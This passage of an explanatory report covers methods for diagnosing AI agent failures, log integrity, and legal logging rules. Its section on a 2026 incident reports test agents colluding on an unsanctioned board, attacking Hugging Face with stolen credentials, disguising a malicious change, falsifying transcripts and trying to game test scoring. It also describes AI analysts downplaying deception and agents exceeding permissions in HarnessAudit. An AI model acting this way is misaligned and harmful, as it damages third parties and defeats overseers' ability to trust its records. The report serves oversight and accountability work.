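The median failed trace needed 8 of its 129 steps to reproduce the failure. The supervisor found an acceptable shorter version for 235 of the 298 failed traces (78.9%), usually on its first attempt. For successful runs, the median trace needed only 4 of its 127 steps to solve the task again.

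One failed trace had 103 steps, and its final code failed 14 tests. The supervisor first kept 8 steps, then tried a different set of 12. Each version failed only 5 of the 14 tests, so the researchers rejected both. The third version also had 12 steps, six of which wrote to files, and it failed the same 14 tests as the original. With a looser check that accepted any failure, the supervisor would have stopped at the first version and lost whatever caused the other nine failures.

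These minimized traces are much quicker to read, but some of the remaining steps may not have caused the failure. Unlike delta debugging, this procedure doesn't check that every remaining step is necessary. The agent also continues live after the last kept step, so it can make the same mistake again even if the kept steps didn't cause it. In coding tasks of this kind, some tests fail until someone fixes the bug, so if the original run never fixed it, a run that changes nothing can fail the same tests. Five of the 235 minimized traces contained no edits by the agent.

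When VERSE itself replays a trace, it stops after the recorded commands and doesn't call a model. No agent is choosing new actions during the replay, so a matching failure is better evidence that the recorded steps caused the original one.

### Repair as a causal test

Minimization shows which steps are enough to bring the failure back. To find out whether the failure depended on one of them, a maintainer can correct that step and let the run continue. Wang and colleagues did this with all 298 failed traces. The supervisor identified a faulty step and edited it, and the agent continued live. One edit turned 50.3% of the failures into successes. Allowing up to five edits raised this to 67.1%, and the supervisor used 1.65 edits on average.

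Some of these runs might have succeeded without the edit, since the agent made new choices after it. The researchers therefore counted an edit as a repair only if a second replay also solved the task. If the agent had a 30% chance of succeeding from that point without any edit, a useless edit would still pass both replays 9% of the time (0.3²).

Requiring a second success gives less protection against luck when the agent's chance of recovering differs between tasks. If the agent always recovers on 30% of the tasks and never on the others, a useless edit still passes on 30% of them. This is a serious possibility here, because the same agent had already solved all of these tasks in another run. But the replay preserves the steps before the edit, which may leave the agent in a position from which it rarely recovers. The study doesn't report how often the agent succeeded from the same points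 without an edit, so it is unclear how much of the 50.3% was luck. Allowing up to five edits also makes a lucky success more likely.

A repair can also mislead because the supervisor could read the failing tests, though not the official fix, and its edit could contain working code. Such an edit may succeed only because the supervisor could solve the task, even if it had blamed the wrong step.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, designed a test that deals with both problems. Their agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, issuing refunds and sending emails. For each of 62 failed runs, a model chose one step and replaced the agent's action with another. The software discarded free-text comments such as the reason for a refund, so the model couldn't use them to pass instructions to the agent. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from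 its own original action:

Causal repair = (success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action)

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, but its lead was too small to be reliable. Its replacement actions led to success 55.8% of the time, while the agent's original actions at the same steps did so only about 4.5% of the time. Luck therefore explains little of the result, and the difference is 51.3 percentage points. But when the researchers restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded, probably because an early restart gives the agent a chance to avoid the mistake.

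Canale and Soulis selected failures that happened repeatedly, which keeps chance recoveries low. Wang and colleagues used tasks the agent could sometimes solve, so they needed the comparison with a plain retry even more. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which covered 1,068 failed reasoning attempts, a retry with a diagnosis succeeded in 18.5% of cases and a plain retry in 15.1%. Without the plain-retry figure, the diagnosis would have seemed far more useful than it was.

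Wang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, by adding a fault to a successful run. They first replayed the run unchanged to confirm that it still solved the task. Of 3,868 added faults, 35.7% made the run fail. The failure rate varied greatly with the type of fault and was 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop but 0.4% for shortening the context. Because so few runs failed after the context was shortened, replays probably seldom fail by chance, and the added faults probably caused most of the failures.

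### Testing a diagnosis with DoVer and REFLECT

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to systems in which one agent plans the work and instructs the others. Such a system may abandon its plan and start again several times in one run, so DoVer splits the log at each new plan. A model names a suspicious step in each attempt, then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step. For each edit, DoVer restores the saved state and runs the system live from there three times.

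Ma and colleagues called a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They called it refuted if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two runs but made little or no progress. Most other cases were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the instruction.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
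| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The remaining diagnoses were partially validated, meaning that the agents got closer to the answer without reaching it.

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, but the agent had already done so, and the task failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed the agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

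Some wrong diagnoses could pass by chance. If a system has a 20% chance of succeeding without any edit, a useless edit will pass the two-out-of-three rule about 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise or extend a run at its end, and neither rescued any of 26 failed cases. But neither method resumed the run from the same point without an edit, so the comparison doesn't measure how often runs succeed by chance. Luan and colleagues' reruns of failed web tasks rarely succeeded, so the effect is probably small for the web tasks, but it could be larger for the mathematics problems.

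DoVer also shows that this kind of test needs a log of the system's state at every step. Ma and colleagues wanted to use failed runs that other researchers had published, but those logs contained only the agents' messages, so they had to run the tasks again and save the state themselves.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) patches a suspected step and replays the run. If the failed run now succeeds, the method uses that as evidence when deciding which step caused the failure. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, with the largest gains on traces of structured tool use.

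According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), REFLECT makes its repair by inserting a message into the recorded conversation. It also tries a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step, which helps separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of simply interrupting the agent. However, it doesn't report how closely the replays match the original runs.

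Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how often a run restored from a saved state differs from the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved identically to each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. As in Liu and Lu's replays, the cause was a hidden source of random numbers, and every copy matched the original once the researchers saved its position too. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. In this test, the differences never changed the final outcome.

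The maintainer must also restore the environment to its state before the mistake. If the stock agent has already sold 1,000 shares, changing the order in its log to 5 doesn't bring back the other 995. The agent would continue with a history that doesn't match the account, and a later failure would be weak evidence about the original order.

### Reading a trace compared with running it

These tests take time and need a working copy of the environment. Asking a model to read the log is much faster and doesn't need that copy, so it matters how often the model finds the right step.

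Wang and colleagues measured this on 1,354 runs that failed after the researchers added a known fault. The supervisor listed the right class of fault in 98.7% of cases, but it listed 2.9 classes on average. Its first guess was right in 62.0% of cases. It identified the exact step in 36.9% of cases and came within one step in 57.3%.

The figure for exact steps is partly a result of the scoring. When the agent had stopped too early, the supervisor always named the message right after the correct one, so it scored 0% for exact steps and 100% within one step. It found the exact step in 95.6% of cases with corrupted tool arguments, which are visible in the log. When the fault was a duplicated retry, it came within one step only 3.7% of the time.

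The steps that caused natural failures were harder to find. On 208 failed runs in which people had marked the steps that led to the failure, the supervisor's first choice was a marked step in 22.6% of cases, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. Reading the log therefore helped, but a maintainer who checked only the suggested step would usually have checked the wrong one.

Scores based on human labels can also be hard to interpret because the labels themselves can be uncertain. On Who&When, a well-known set of labeled failures, *DAAF* (2026) reports 48.0% accuracy for its own method on runs of automatically generated agent systems and 25.9% on runs of handcrafted ones. But Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from the same set and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others, so some of its apparent mistakes may have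 been reasonable answers.

A high score can be misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of failures. That strategy works less well for repairing a run. When Canale and Soulis forced one model to change only the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. They also found that how often a model agreed with others about the faulty step was only loosely related to how well it repaired it. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth for repairs.

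Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why rereading can't always settle the question. Suppose there are two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and each needs a different repair. Let β measure how much the evidence overlaps: it is 1 if the log would look the same under both causes and 0 if the log reveals which one it was. For someone who makes the best possible use of the log, but gets no new evidence:

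P(wrong repair) ≥ λ(1 − λ)β²

A test that runs something can produce new evidence. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the overlaps of the results of each test, then after n tests:

P(wrong repair) ≤ ½ × β × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ

The stock agent may have failed because the model confused dollars with shares, or because the tool's description wrongly defined "quantity" as a dollar amount. If the log doesn't include that description, it looks much the same in both cases. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, even a perfect reader will choose the wrong repair at least 20% of the time. After two tests with an overlap of 0.5 each, the error rate is at most about 11%. A useful test would be to correct the description and rerun the model's decision several times. Having another model read the same log would not lower β, however confident its answer sounded.

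A practical compromise is to let a model suggest a few steps and then test them. The supervisor's confidence can help decide which suggestions to test first. In the 45% of diagnoses where it was most confident, it was correct about 95% of the time, although those runs had faults added to them.

### When several changes would each have prevented the failure

A maintainer may find that two different repairs both work. The stock agent sold too many shares because the model entered the wrong quantity and because the tool had no limit on the size of an order. Correcting either would have prevented the sale, so neither is the only cause. With other pairs of faults, either one is enough to ruin the run:

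| How two faults combine | Repair only A | Repair only B | Repair both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure needs both | Success | Success | Success |
| Either is enough | Failure | Failure | Success |

In the second row, testing one repair at a time makes both faults look harmless. A refuted diagnosis in DoVer could therefore be correct but incomplete. This may also partly explain why more of Wang and colleagues' runs succeeded when the supervisor could make up to five edits. Minimization can also miss causes. The page that crashed Mozilla contained several menus, and delta debugging kept only one, though any of the others might also have caused the crash.

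Canale and Soulis describe a run in which a customer should have received an email about compensation for late deliveries, but the email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models suggested repairs at three different steps:

| Change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
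| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Models that chose step 34 would be counted as wrong if the label named step 43 as the cause, even though two of them probably found a useful repair. The choice of repair also mattered, because looking up a different order at step 34 helped much less. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

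Runs with several attempts cause the same trouble for human reviewers. In 9 of the 14 uncertain cases that Ma and colleagues found, the system had tried several plans, and each could fail for its own reason. In 5 cases, the problem lay between two agents. For example, one agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the other clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. (Some cases had more than one source of uncertainty.)

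A bug report is more useful if it states what was changed and how the results compared, instead of naming "the cause". For example, it might say, "The tool refused the recorded order in 20 of 20 replays with a limit on order size, and the sale went through in 20 of 20 without the limit." Another person can check that claim, and it leaves the maintainer free to choose another repair.

Some failures have no single faulty step. *Before the Fall* compares how often an agent fails when it continues from a recorded beginning with how often it fails when it starts afresh. If it fails much more often from the recorded beginning, something in the recorded steps made failure more likely. Of 25 natural failures, 13 fitted this pattern. In 5, the agent was already likely to fail before its first step, and the other 7 gave unstable results. When an agent was already likely to fail before its first step,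 correcting one action in the log is unlikely to help the next run, and the maintainer may have to change the instructions, tools or model.

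## Whether the log itself can be trusted

All of these methods start from the log, so a false or incomplete log can lead a maintainer to the wrong repair. It can also affect who pays for the damage. Suppose a customer complains that the stock agent sold 1,000 shares, and the company that runs the agent produces a log containing an order for 5. To settle the dispute, someone has to answer four questions:

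- Has anyone changed the log since the recorder wrote it?
- Were the entries true when the recorder wrote them?
- Does the log include everything relevant?
- Can somebody outside the company examine it?

### What a hash chain can detect

The usual protection against later changes is a hash chain. It relies on a hash function, H, whose short code changes completely when a single character of the data does. The recorder computes each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

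h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Here is a log of the sale, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

```
1  order: sell 1000 shares of Acme        h1 = 4be7
2  broker: filled, 1000 shares at $190    h2 = 91c0
3  message to user: "Your order is done"  h3 = d25a
```

If someone changes 1000 to 5 in the first entry, h₁ changes, and so do h₂ and h₃, because each depends on the code before it. Anyone who kept the original final code, d25a, can recompute the chain and find that its final code no longer matches.

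The chain alone doesn't stop the company from editing the entry and recomputing all three codes. A digital signature limits who can do this. The recorder signs h₃ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if the company holds the private key, it can also sign the edited log. To rule that out, it has to give h₃ right after the run to someone else, such as the customer or a timestamping service that signs the code and the date.

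Even then, the chain answers only the first question. If the *place_order* tool had wrongly reported a sale of 5 shares, the recorder would have hashed the false entry like any other. If the agent had placed a second order through a program that the recorder didn't cover, the three recorded entries would still form a valid chain. Someone could have deleted entry 3 before h₃ left the company, and entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain. The company can also keep a sealed log on its own server and refuse to show it to anyone.

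### A sealed recorder and its limits

The recorder in *NovaFabric* saves each run as a folder of files, called a capsule, and seals it in three ways. A signature links the contents to a key. A timestamp from an outside service shows that the capsule existed by a certain date. An entry in an append-only log that uses hashes makes it hard to remove or replace the capsule later without anyone noticing.

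The details of a seal matter. Among other changes since the software's published evaluation, the seal now covers file names, and a timestamp counts only if it passes verification. Before the seal covered file names, someone might have been able to swap the names of two files without breaking it.

The software can also report that a capsule is intact but not trusted. This means the files match the signature, but the person checking has no good reason to believe that the key belongs to the supposed signer. A developer can set up a private certificate authority, which certifies who owns a key, with a single command. A customer who doesn't already trust the developer has little reason to trust its certificates.

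The recorder can leave gaps too. By default, it logs any error it runs into and lets the agent carry on. This is sensible for a business that doesn't want a broken recorder to stop its work, but the agent may do something important while the recorder is failing. A valid seal on the resulting capsule shows only that nobody has changed what the recorder saved.

The agent may have written to the capsule, so the software treats the capsule as untrusted after the run. For example, it removes links that the agent may have planted among the files and records the removal. These precautions also protect a maintainer who opens a capsule attached to a stranger's bug report.

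### Comparing records that the agent doesn't control

To find out whether an entry was true when the recorder wrote it, someone has to compare it with other evidence. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built this into HarnessAudit, a framework for testing whether agents stay within their permissions. It takes its evidence from "channels that agents cannot manipulate or anticipate" instead of from the agents' own accounts. A test has three phases:

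1. **Setup.** The framework creates simulated services and gives each agent permission to use certain tools and data. It also prepares rules for judging the run, which the agents can't see.
2. **Execution.** The framework logs every tool call, every access to data and every message between agents. It also saves a snapshot of the environment before and after the run.
3. **Judging.** When the run is over, the framework loads the hidden rules and applies them to the logs and snapshots.

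The snapshots provide a check on the log. If a customer's record differs between the two snapshots but the log contains no change to it, the log is incomplete or something else changed the record. If the log contains a refund that is missing from the second snapshot, the refund failed, something reversed it, or the entry is false.

The team tested ten combinations of models and harnesses on 210 tasks. Agents could complete a task and still break the rules, and longer runs had more violations. Most violations involved agents opening data they had no permission to use or passing information to the wrong agent.

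This was easier than checking an agent in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the services and could save their complete state. A maintainer can't copy a real broker's database, but the customer can ask the broker for its own record of the sale.

A second record helps most if its errors are independent of the first record's errors. If the harness's log and the broker's record each get 1% of sales wrong, and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one sale in 10,000. A report that the company generated from the first record will repeat every mistake in it.

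### The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

HarnessAudit's principle depends on agents being unable to reach the recorder, and an incident in July 2026 showed that this condition can fail. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

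The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent had looked up the time, and checked this method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

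**Testing whether the transcripts were complete.** Some agent must have written each message on the board, directly or through a script, so if the transcripts were complete, the investigators should have been able to trace any message to a transcript. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them.

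OpenAI then provided a larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and another 6 to a particular agent. They could not trace the remaining message, so the agents in the larger set probably wrote more than 95% of the messages. Many transcripts still lacked some of the agent's activity, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

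Without this test, the investigators might have based their report on transcripts that left out most of the attack. The larger set also showed that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, apparently in small experiments. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out. A hash chain would not have helped, because it can't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

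Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers also tended to take the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents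 in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The report therefore gives stronger evidence of what the agents did than of what they didn't do. A person can check a quoted passage, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends heavily on the AI readers having missed little. An early AI search for deception missed all of the falsified entries.

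About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. After the incident, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access," so the investigators could not run tests on it that could have shown why those agents behaved as they did. For example, one agent wrote that the attack was outside its task, but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. With the model, an investigator could have restarted similar agents from that point with a solvable task, or without the other agents' messages, and counted how many still joined the attack. Instead, the investigators had only the agents' written reasoning, which is weak evidence of what caused their behavior.

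### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the company's safeguards, how the behavior had arisen in training, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, covers the events before and after the attack. The investigators had not seen that report or checked its claims.

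OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The private version contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. Some of the others appear only as paraphrases, which readers can't compare with the originals. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

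Some readers found these terms unacceptable. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. That reader also warned that using one of the models involved to read the transcripts would fail badly if the models were working together against people. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and could refuse access next time. This reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Others defended the investigators, pointing out that OpenAI had let them return twice and that their report was much better than having only the company's own account.

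The investigators describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and the company stated that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted. They took no payment beyond the free credits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) calls the sharing of staff time and data "an excellent precedent." But in a footnote to the full report, the investigators say they knew their work could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

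The two accounts are compatible. The report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators found the gaps in the first transcripts with their own test. But they could do this only because the company kept inviting them back. Their report is good evidence for the events it describes but provides little information about what happened outside the agreed period.

### When the operator is also the party at fault

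OpenAI ran the agents, stored the transcripts and chose the first ones that the investigators saw. A user who reports a bug in a hosted agent is in a similar position to the investigators, because the company has the log and the user may have only what appeared on the screen. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the maintainer has to trust a log that the user could have edited. But if replaying the actions produced the same results, that would be good evidence that the recorded actions and results are genuine.

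A record kept by the other side helps in both cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not realize its own models were responsible until at least a week after they began misbehaving, and by then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

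OpenAI's transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access on July 13. The agents' motives are less clear. The Decoder describes the goal as stealing test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents, an AI reader labeled about 60% as trying to learn how the test was scored and about 30% as trying to steal solutions, but many cases were ambiguous and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. A victim's log can show what an attacker did, but in this case the agents' stated reasons were in OpenAI's transcripts.

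An operator can make its logs more credible before anything goes wrong by sending the final hash of each run to the user. If the log changes later, the user can prove it with the hash. But the hash doesn't give the user access to the log, so a contract or a law has to provide that access.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI safety components in products such as machinery. Many ordinary coding agents probably fall outside these groups.

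artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the basic rule, under which a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention hashes or signatures, and it doesn't require logs complete enough for replay. It sets specific minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

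Two other articles deal with storage. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so an employer whose supplier keeps all the logs may have nothing to store.

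These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only finished standard for high-risk systems covers quality management, so companies don't yet have an official EU standard for logging. *NovaFabric* says that its exports provide evidence for compliance but don't amount to compliance.

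### Keeping logs and deleting them

Six months may be too short for some bugs. If a customer discovers the wrong sale when preparing a tax return ten months later, the company may already have legally deleted the log. But keeping logs longer means keeping more personal data, which hackers could steal and employees could misuse. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and the AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless that law requires otherwise.

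Deletion also conflicts with hash chains. If the company deletes the second entry of the stock agent's log because it contains personal data, nobody can recompute h₂, so nobody can check the chain. One solution is to hash each entry separately and then chain these hashes:

fᵢ = H(entry i, random number i)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, fᵢ)

The company can then delete the second entry and its random number but keep f₂. The chain still works, and anyone checking it can tell there was a second entry. The random number is necessary because some data is easy to guess. An eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer could quickly hash them all to find the one that matches.

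This proves that an entry existed, but its contents are gone. If the contents caused the failure, a maintainer can no longer reproduce it from the log. A company can reduce this loss by deleting ordinary logs early and keeping logs of runs with a reported failure for longer, but it will still lose the evidence of failures that nobody has noticed.

### Machine-generated records in US courts

In a US federal court, a party that presents a log must first authenticate it by offering enough evidence that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party can authenticate a machine's output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process produces an accurate result. For an agent's log, an engineer could explain how the recorder works and how the company stores its files.

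An authentic log can still contain false statements. For example, it can accurately record that the model wrote "I sold $1,000 of Acme" when the agent had sold $190,000. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. It also describes a 2025 memo warning that abolishing the rule could cause trouble for simple machine-generated evidence.

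A proposed Rule 707 would deal with reliability separately. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet roughly the same standard as an expert's testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal. The legal group WLF (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would cover a computer printout.

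The rule is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that oversees the federal rules sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions plans for a small conference on the draft in the fall.

If the rule returns, its wording could matter a lot for evidence about agents. A list of the stock agent's orders is much like a printout, but an AI reader's conclusion about why the agent placed them is closer to an expert's opinion. The other side would have good reason to ask how often the AI reader is wrong.
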